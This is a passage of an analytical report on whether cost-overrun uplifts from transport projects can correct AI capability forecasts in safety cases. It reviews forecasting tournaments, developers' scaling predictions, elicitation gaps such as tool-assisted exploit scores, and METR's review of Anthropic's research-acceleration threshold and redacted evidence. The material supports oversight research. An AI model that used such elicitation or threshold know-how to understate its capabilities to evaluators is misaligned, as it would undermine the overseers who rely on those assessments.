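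Project type may not have been the best basis for the classes. In *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?*, Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2004) studied 111 of the international projects. Leaving out the ten slowest, they found that each extra year between the decision to build and opening was associated with an additional overrun of about 4.6 percentage points. After they accounted for duration, project type had no significant effect. But duration explained only about 12% of the variation in overruns. A reference class also has to use features that are known when someone makes the prediction, and at approval an official has only a forecast of duration.

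Flyvbjerg believed his uplifts were probably too low. Well-managed projects may be more likely to keep good data, and managers with bad results have reason to withhold them. Managers filling in a questionnaire can also choose whichever estimate and version of the final cost look best together. He still did not adjust the uplifts, because any correction would have been a guess and would have brought back the subjectivity he was trying to remove. Developers who publish their own forecasting records would have the same opportunities to select favourable data.

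The two studies give very different figures for similar work. Most new roads count as standard civil engineering, so a £100 million road would need a budget of £144 million with the Treasury's upper bound and £115 million with the P50 transport uplift. Flyvbjerg attributed the gap mainly to timing, because Mott MacDonald mostly used estimates made before approval, whereas he used estimates made at approval or later. An uplift is therefore valid only for estimates made at the same stage as the ones it was derived from. For projects already under construction, Flyvbjerg suggested shrinking the uplift in proportion to the money spent, so that a 57% uplift falls to about 34% once 40% of the budget is spent. He had no comparable data for estimates made before approval and left planners to judge how much larger the uplift should be.

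### Choosing between P50 and P80

Flyvbjerg's advice is to use P80 or higher for a stand-alone project and to keep P50 mainly for funders who can move money between many projects. For a £300 million metro, the choice is between budgets of £471 million and £420 million. (The 2004 guidance prints £504 million for the P80 budget, but that is the P90 figure.)

This advice for departments is flawed because Flyvbjerg's guidance treats the P50 value and the average overrun as the same, which is true only if overruns are spread evenly around the middle. In the invented example above, the P50 is 12% but the average is about 23%, because one project overran by 90%. Ten budgets at P50 would total £1,120 million, while the projects cost £1,232 million. The department would be £112 million short even if it moved all unspent money to the projects that needed it. To break even across many projects, it should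 use the average.

Real overruns are skewed in the same direction. In Flyvbjerg's slightly larger international sample, the average overrun for bridges and tunnels was about 34%, above the P50 uplift of 23%. For roads and rail, the average exceeded the P50 uplift by about five percentage points.

A high percentile can also weaken cost control, because project teams tend to spend the money available to them. Flyvbjerg recommended combining uplifts with incentives against overspending, such as making local authorities pay part of any overrun. This objection to P80 doesn't apply to capability forecasts, because a higher forecast doesn't make the model more capable. However, it will sometimes lead a developer to delay a release or add safeguards for a model that turns out not to need them.

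### The conditions behind the derivation

Both studies needed many finished projects. About 34 of the 172 road projects lie above the P80 value. A single ship lift provides no distribution, so the published figure is one observation adjusted by judgement. Mott MacDonald advised against applying its guidance directly to projects with a large element of research, which would include most work on frontier AI.

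Every cost overrun was expressed as a percentage of the estimated cost, so a small bypass and a large tunnel could go into the same calculation. Capability forecasts, however, use percentage points on different tests, months until a threshold, and lengths of task. Even a ten-point error on an easy benchmark may have little in common with a ten-point error on a hard one, so anyone pooling such errors has to decide what makes them equivalent.

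The third condition was a fixed point at which to take the estimate. Public projects have one because a government must formally approve them. The measured overrun depends heavily on which point is used. In Mott MacDonald's study, the average cost overrun was 38% measured from the outline case and 21% from the contract award. A developer may revise a capability forecast repeatedly during training. Unless it records a version at a set moment, such as the decision to start a training run, someone can later pick the version that came closest to the actual result.

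Finally, the outturn had to be observable. Final costs appear in accounts, but benefits were much harder to check. Some business cases did not state the expected benefits, and most projects had no later review that might have measured them. Mott MacDonald recorded an average benefits shortfall of 2%, based partly on interviewees' impressions, and considered the data too weak to support an uplift. Flyvbjerg did not produce an uplift for benefits either. HM Treasury instead told officials to test how far benefits could fall before a project stopped being worthwhile. A safeguard's effectiveness is closer to a benefit than to a cost, so neither study provides a precedent for correcting estimates of it.

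Even when all four conditions hold, the uplift is useful only if the errors in new estimates are similar to those in the old ones. Flyvbjerg found no improvement in transport estimates over 70 years, which justified using old projects to correct new budgets. But in the returns that departments sent to the Treasury, the average cost overrun fell from 37.6% in 1990–91 to 12.0% in 1994–95, so an uplift based on the first year would have been about three times as large as needed four years later.

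## How accurate outside forecasts of AI capabilities have been

The UK uplifts are based on about 300 finished projects. The nearest equivalent for AI is a much smaller set of dated forecasts, made since 2019 by people outside the developers and later compared with the results. Forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low, while forecasts of how much AI would help people with practical work have more often been too high, so the direction of an uplift depends on which kind of forecast it is based on.

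### Test scores

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and experts in fields such as AI and biology. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results, as listed in the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

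| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four events happened, although superforecasters had given them an average chance of 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%. This suggests that both groups underestimated progress, but the four errors were far from independent, because the advances in language models that raised one score also raised the others. Setting an uplift also requires the size of the error, and these probabilities show only its direction.

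The same participants expected too much of climate technology. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. A reference class covering all technology forecasts would therefore mix underestimates with overestimates.

In a later survey, 421 people forecast scores directly between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025. In the table, a positive error means the forecast was too low.

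| Benchmark | Best score when the survey was open | Median forecast | Result | Error | Error as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems, where 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | +3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points | −8% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points | +32% |
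| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points | +21% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points | +2% |

Epoch AI concluded that the median forecasts were mostly about right. At the time, it listed the OSWorld result as 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%. With the correction, two of the five forecasts were more than ten points too low, and only the SWE-bench Verified forecast was clearly too high.

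The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, 40%, was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, when no earlier model had exceeded 2%. The median forecast among people who had already answered was about 30 points too low, and o3 had beaten it a year early. People who answered after the announcement overshot by about 10 points. These errors almost cancelled out in the combined median.

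Part of the Cybench error came from an outdated starting point. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45%. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points, which from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and an error of 10 points instead of 20. Some also assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

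The actual results were uncertain too. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and other recent models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. For FrontierMath, OpenAI measured the starting score of 24% and Epoch AI measured the final score, but Epoch AI's own tests of o3 produced only about 19%. Errors of a few points may therefore be due as much to the measurements as to the forecasts.

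Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the four benchmarks other than OSWorld, an average of 80% of the ranges contained the result, with 87% for SWE-bench Verified and only 70% for Cybench. Respondents did worse on the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where only 58% of the ranges contained the result. Revenue reached $30.4 billion, against a median forecast of $16 billion.

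The organisers recruited respondents mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A more typical, less enthusiastic group might well have forecast lower scores and been further off.

Respondents to the survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were, a question much closer to a safety case. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Epoch AI scored all three as having happened. But in May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the last one unscored because OpenAI had rewritten the framework that defined the ratings.

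Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, ran a tournament on AI progress with cash prizes. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. They covered test scores, chip performance, share prices and numbers of research papers. To compare errors across these different units, he calculated the percentile of Metaculus's forecast distribution at which each result fell. If forecasts are unbiased, the results should spread evenly across the percentiles.

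In the forecasting tournament, benchmark results tended to fall at high percentiles of the forecast distributions, which means that forecasters had expected too little. Results for computing power and research papers fell at low percentiles, as did those for economic indicators, though less clearly. These errors roughly cancelled out across all the questions, so an uplift calculated from the whole tournament would have been close to zero and would have left the benchmark forecasts uncorrected.

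Prieto doubts that some of the other indicators have much to do with AI progress. One of them tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The forecasts were also poor overall. About 30% did worse than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers, and overestimates were often large. An uplift can correct an average error, but it can't do much about errors this scattered.

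### Trends against judgement

Extending a trend is an alternative to asking forecasters. In the persuasion tournament, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. AI test scores are neither, so the result is weak evidence for using trends to forecast them.

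Time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time, provide a more direct test. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months, based on 11 models released between 2019 and 2025. It projected that if this trend continued and the results carried over to real work, there was an 80% chance that a model able to do a month's work (167 hours) would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At the faster pace of 2024 and 2025, such a model could arrive as early as the beginning of 2027.

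So far the faster pace has been more accurate. METR estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought the best model to a little under three hours a year later. METR instead estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. That estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower end is about twice what the trend implied.

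One forecaster's judgement moved her forecast above the trend, which was the right direction, but not far enough. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher because progress seemed to be speeding up. She gave an 80% chance that the figure would be about 40 hours or less. By 5 March she thought her forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours.

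In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters also shortened their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Errors in a growth rate compound. Over one year, the time horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four, so a forecast that wrongly assumed the slower rate would be too low by a factor of 2.4. Over two years, it would be too low by a factor of about six, so a percentage uplift that corrects one-year forecasts would be far too small for two-year ones.

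In a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026, experts predicted that the best time horizon at an 80% success rate would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most of the predicted gain had therefore occurred with more than seven months of the year left.

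Another large forecasting error concerned the pace of AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared their computer model with METR's November estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that much acceleration less than a 4% chance. The actual speed-up is itself an estimate, though, and METR would not have been surprised by any total between 1.3 and 3 times. Outsiders also can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

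The record for 2026 probably exaggerates the tendency to underestimate. A best score can only go up, so a forecast can be shown to be too low long before its deadline, but it can't be shown to be too high until the deadline arrives. People also have more reason to write about a surprise than about a year that went as expected. The 2025 survey avoided both problems because its organisers collected forecasts in advance and scored them at the end of the year. They are repeating it for 2026 (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*), and those results will be better evidence than the forecasts already declared wrong.

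Some of the 2026 forecasts may be impossible to score, so even a large error could go unmeasured. METR's tests included only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra doubts that her colleagues can create enough harder tasks to measure time horizons through the end of the year. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

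Longer tasks might not solve the problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the time-horizon trend depends on how much harder tasks become for a model as they take a person longer. That relationship is roughly linear over the current range, up to about 30 hours, but there is no reason in principle why it should stay linear. If it became flatter or steeper, growth in the measured time horizon could speed up or slow down even if the pace of AI progress stayed the same.

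### Effects outside tests

Forecasters have also erred in the other direction, overestimating how much AI would help people in a controlled trial. METR ran the trial in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks, on projects the developers knew well, to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. The developers actually took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

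METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, instead found that AI made developers between 4% and 20% faster. METR thought this was an underestimate, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to risk having to work without it. An uplift based on the 2025 trial would have lowered expectations just as the tools were becoming useful.

The contrast is sharper in biology, where forecasters have predicted both test scores and practical effects. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that arise in laboratory experiments. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters predicted when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most thought this would happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025,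 within months of the survey, so these forecasts were wrong by about five years or more.

Forecasters then made the opposite error about a trial in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks.

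| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five successes without AI and four with it. That is too few to show whether AI helped a little, but enough to rule out the typical forecast that 27% of novices would succeed with AI, which would have meant about 20 successes.

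The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, while superforecasters came closest. But in the persuasion tournament, experts were less wrong than superforecasters about AI. This is probably because superforecasters expect less change than experts do, which makes them more accurate than experts only when little changes. If so, an uplift derived from one group's errors could be wrong for another group's forecasts, even on the same question.

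The trial may also have understated what the models could do. A co-author, writing for METR (2026), notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although the models could have used pictures to diagnose a failing experiment. Novices may need more than eight weeks to learn to get good advice from a model, and outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, also reports signs that AI helped modestly with individual steps. The forecasts were clearly too high for this trial, but perhaps less so for a skilled and patient user, the user a safety case has to consider.

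After seeing the results of this one trial, the forecasters cut their predictions sharply. They now expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat with 2030 models. Nobody has yet reported a repeat that would test the new predictions.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons derived from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. He concludes that forecasts based on METR's time-horizon trend are far too high. This is a fair objection to reading a time horizon as the length of real project that a model can finish alone. It does not show that the trend overestimated later scores on METR's own kind of task,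 where the long-run version of the trend underestimated them.

### Whether the errors share a direction and a size

Forecasts of benchmark scores were too low in the persuasion tournament, the Metaculus tournament, the virology study and most of the 2025 survey, but the size of the error varied. The survey's five errors ranged from 8% too high to 32% too low, even though the same respondents were forecasting over the same year. Applying the method Flyvbjerg used for British transport schemes to these five errors gives a P50 uplift of 3% and a P80 uplift of 21%.

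In the hypothetical example, where a model is forecast to complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks, these uplifts raise the forecast to 41% and 48%, both below the 50% threshold. But Cybench was the only hacking test in the survey, and using its error alone would raise the forecast to 53%. A reviewer would have to choose between all five benchmarks, four of which have little to do with hacking, and Cybench alone, which is relevant but provides only one error. The five benchmarks are also not independent, since unusually fast or slow AI progress in a given year would affect results on all of them.

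The evidence does not support a single correction for all forecasts of practical effects. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in both trials, but underestimated how far OpenAI's risk ratings and the companies' revenue would rise. Adding an uplift based on benchmark forecasts to the virologists' forecast for the novice trial would have made it less accurate. A safety case would therefore need separate corrections for forecasts of benchmark scores and forecasts of practical effects.

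Even for benchmark scores, this record comes from outsiders who had not seen the next models. Developers know what they are training and can measure it partway through, so their errors may be smaller or in another direction. The outside record gives a reviewer enough reason to be suspicious of a low forecast of a test score, but it is too small and varied to determine how many points to add.

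## How accurate developers' own capability predictions have been

Developers can test a model partway through training and know what they plan to do next, so their predictions should be more accurate than those of outside forecasters, who have mostly underestimated test scores. An uplift for a developer's predictions would have to be based on the developer's own past errors, few of which are public. Developers have published some accurate numerical predictions about the first stage of training, but their statements about dangerous capabilities are usually too vague to score.

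### Predictions from smaller models

A developer can predict how a large model will perform by training much smaller models in the same way and extending the trend. OpenAI described how it did this for GPT-4 in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its researchers wanted to know the model's final pretraining loss, where lower is better, on a body of company code that they had kept out of the training data. They fitted a curve to the smaller models' results:

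L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants chosen to fit the results. Because b is negative, the loss falls towards c, but never below it, as computing power grows. Each of the smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and it was very accurate.

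OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a programming test. It excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. The predictions were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The excluded problems matter more for a safety case, because there is no trend to extend when small models almost never succeed at a task, and this is likely to be the situation for many dangerous capabilities.

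The company planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before training later models, and hoped that other developers would too. It doesn't appear to have published any since.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta predicted its largest model's score on a set of school science questions. Meta first predicted how much probability the model would give to the correct answers, then converted this into a score. The method extrapolated across a roughly 10,000-fold increase in computing power and slightly underestimated the model's actual score.

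Other researchers have found that such accuracy depends on the test. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), Owen predicted the scores of models trained with ten times more computing power than the models his predictions were based on. His average error was 6 percentage points for a score that combined many tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that scores followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of the cases they reviewed. An inability argument usually depends on a narrow skill, so Owen's larger error is more relevant. If a developer forecast a score of 40% on a set of hacking tasks, an 18-point underestimate would mean an actual score of 58%, above a threshold of 50%.

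Researchers have also tried to predict the performance of agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on past models, then used one to predict that the best agents would solve 87% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the prediction was about six points too high. The median human forecast, 88%, was about seven points too high. Developers could use the same method, but this prediction came from outside researchers using public scores, so its error doesn't measure developers' own accuracy.

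### What better testing has added

Even a perfect forecast of a model's first test result leaves out what people later get the model to do. This difference, called the elicitation gap, has sometimes been very large. In April 2024, Meta published a set of security tests called CyberSecEval 2, on which language models did poorly at exploiting software flaws. Two months later, Google's *Project Naptime* repeated some of the tests, giving the models repeated attempts and a debugger, a code browser and other tools that a human researcher would use. The top score rose from 5% to 100% on one group of tests and from 24% to 76% on another. Some of the gain came from the extra attempts, but an attacker could also try repeatedly.

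METR found smaller gaps in *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024), which tested agents based on GPT-4. OpenAI's further training of the model after its launch raised the agents' success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's own improvements added 8 points, which could have been due to chance. Davidson and colleagues reviewed evidence on many such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They estimated that most improved scores as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost.

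A developer can also measure part of the gap before release. In 2025, OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. The altered model still performed worse than o3, an existing model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk threshold. Such a test gives better evidence than an ordinary one, but it covers only the techniques OpenAI's staff knew at the time.

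None of these gaps is strictly a forecast error, because no one had predicted how much later testers would gain. A reviewer could still calculate an uplift from them by treating each first score as a prediction of the best later score, as a safety case implicitly does. But the gaps range from 8 to 95 points and come from different models, tests and amounts of effort. They also come disproportionately from cases that someone thought worth reinvestigating, so their average would probably be too high for an ordinary test.

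### Statements about thresholds

Developers usually make their predictions about dangerous capabilities in system cards, which describe a new model and its test results. In the February 2025 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 three months later. OpenAI predicted the same month as Anthropic that its models would soon cross its High threshold for biology, and in July it treated its ChatGPT agent as having done so.

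Both predictions look accurate, but neither company had established that its model had crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic acted because it could no longer rule out that its model had crossed it, and OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence. The outcomes that appear to confirm the predictions were decisions about safeguards, made by the same companies that had issued the predictions.

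Google made a vaguer prediction in the spring of 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months. In November it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached that level. This doesn't make the prediction wrong, because Google had only called the outcome possible. OpenAI's "may meet" statement about Astra can't be scored for the same reason.

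An assessment can also reach the right conclusion on weak evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees because the available tests had largely become too easy for the model, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own later tests supported it. A record of outcomes would list this assessment as a success and leave out its problems.

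METR also pointed out that Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI took over research completely, but had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before then. This criticism soon became more important.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Acceleration of this kind counts towards Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which the company meets once it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up research considerably, but not yet by a factor of two.

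METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. An upward correction of 1.6% would have put that estimate above the threshold of two. METR suggested that describing the factor as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

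Anthropic's Risk Report covered models the company had by 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Its staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

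METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It applies to tasks with clear goals and checkable results, so it may not hold for messier work. The main public evidence is an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

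The estimate depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave METR values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's models may be less tailored to benchmarks than other companies', or its earlier models' scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration would come from an elicitation gap that had since closed.

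METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the August statement compared the pace of research with what it would have been without AI. The speedup from AI alone could be below two even if total progress had doubled. The threshold applies to total progress, so the statement could have been accurate and still misled a reader who took it as reassurance about the threshold.

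Anthropic said it redacted most of the key evidence to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### When Anthropic met its threshold

In early November, Anthropic warned in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it filed an amendment saying that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner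 points out that the statements can both be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research.

Others would give a different date for when Anthropic crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged on 6 November that it had already done so. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. METR's review allows for a crossing by 15 July. A January prediction that Anthropic would meet the threshold in September would have been two months late by METR's earliest date and two months early by Anthropic's.

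### Error, caution and incentive

Developers may have underestimated progress because it was hard to predict, since people with no stake in Anthropic's safety case underestimated it too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the METR team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Published estimates also rose as data came in. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in late September, the card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7, and METR later put it at 1.9. Part of the last increase came from adding recent internal models. The data from public models alone could be read as one sudden jump followed by growth at the old rate, so someone working from older data could have arrived at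 a lower figure in good faith.

Caution has the opposite effect, making the official date of a threshold crossing earlier than the real one. Anthropic declared its research threshold met before observing the required progress in its models, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their biological safeguards without proof that they had to. A forecast that correctly predicted the real date would therefore look too late, and an uplift calculated from official dates would be too large.

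The evidence that incentives affected the estimates is weaker. Anthropic's public statement in August was more reassuring than its private one, as one would expect if it wanted to avoid alarm. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company also played down danger in its stock market filing. But it describes AI-driven research as the company's core business plan, and investors would probably welcome news that research was accelerating. Anthropic also gave METR the private version and agreed that METR could disclose whether it had redacted anything. These facts are as consistent with Anthropic rounding an uncertain number in the convenient direction as with strategic misrepresentation.

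If a developer changes a threshold after someone has forecast when a model will cross it, there is no longer a matching outcome to compare with the forecast. Before the August report, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, did not object to the change for automated research but worried that the new weapons threshold covered too few of the ways a model could help to make a weapon. He expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell such changes from legitimate updates.

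### How many predictions are usable

A prediction is usable only if it includes a number or a date and the developer has published what happened. The count below covers the best-documented cases.

| Developer | Numerical predictions with a published result | Predictions in words, followed by a decision or finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 (GPT-4's loss and its HumanEval results) | 2 (biology in 2025, cybersecurity in 2026) |
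| Anthropic | 0 | 2 (chemical to nuclear misuse in 2025, faster research in 2026) |
| Google | 0 | 1 (cybersecurity in 2025) |
| Meta | 1 (Llama 3 on science questions) | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 5 |

The HumanEval groups count as one prediction because they share a model and a test. The count excludes Anthropic's August statement because it was an estimate of the current pace. A search through every system card would probably find more predictions stated in words, but the size of their errors can't be measured.

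Three numerical pairs of prediction and outcome are far fewer than the ten that Flyvbjerg suggests for a reference class. The prediction errors were small, so an uplift based on them would be close to zero. But all three pairs are from 2024 or earlier and concern the results of pretraining, and none involves a dangerous capability.

Some predictions cannot be checked yet. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more than 60% chance that AI will be able to do research and development without people by the end of 2028, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). Even once the outcome is known, a single forecast will reveal little about his accuracy.

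A good record would also need a stable measure of the result. A forecast of modest improvement for Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 would have been right on the company's benchmark index, where the model was 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5, a gap Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. The same forecast would have been wrong on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

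*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that errors in the recorded human working times could shift a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, so a developer's forecast of the growth rate would be easier to score than its forecast of a particular model's time horizon.

Developers probably have more predictions than they publish. METR's list of the internal data it saw at Anthropic includes "forecasts of a future model's metrics", which Anthropic could compare with the results after training that model. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report already has a section, less than a page long, that reviews the company's safety goals and its decisions about developing and releasing models. The section's title doesn't mention past capability forecasts.

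## How accurate claims about safeguards have been

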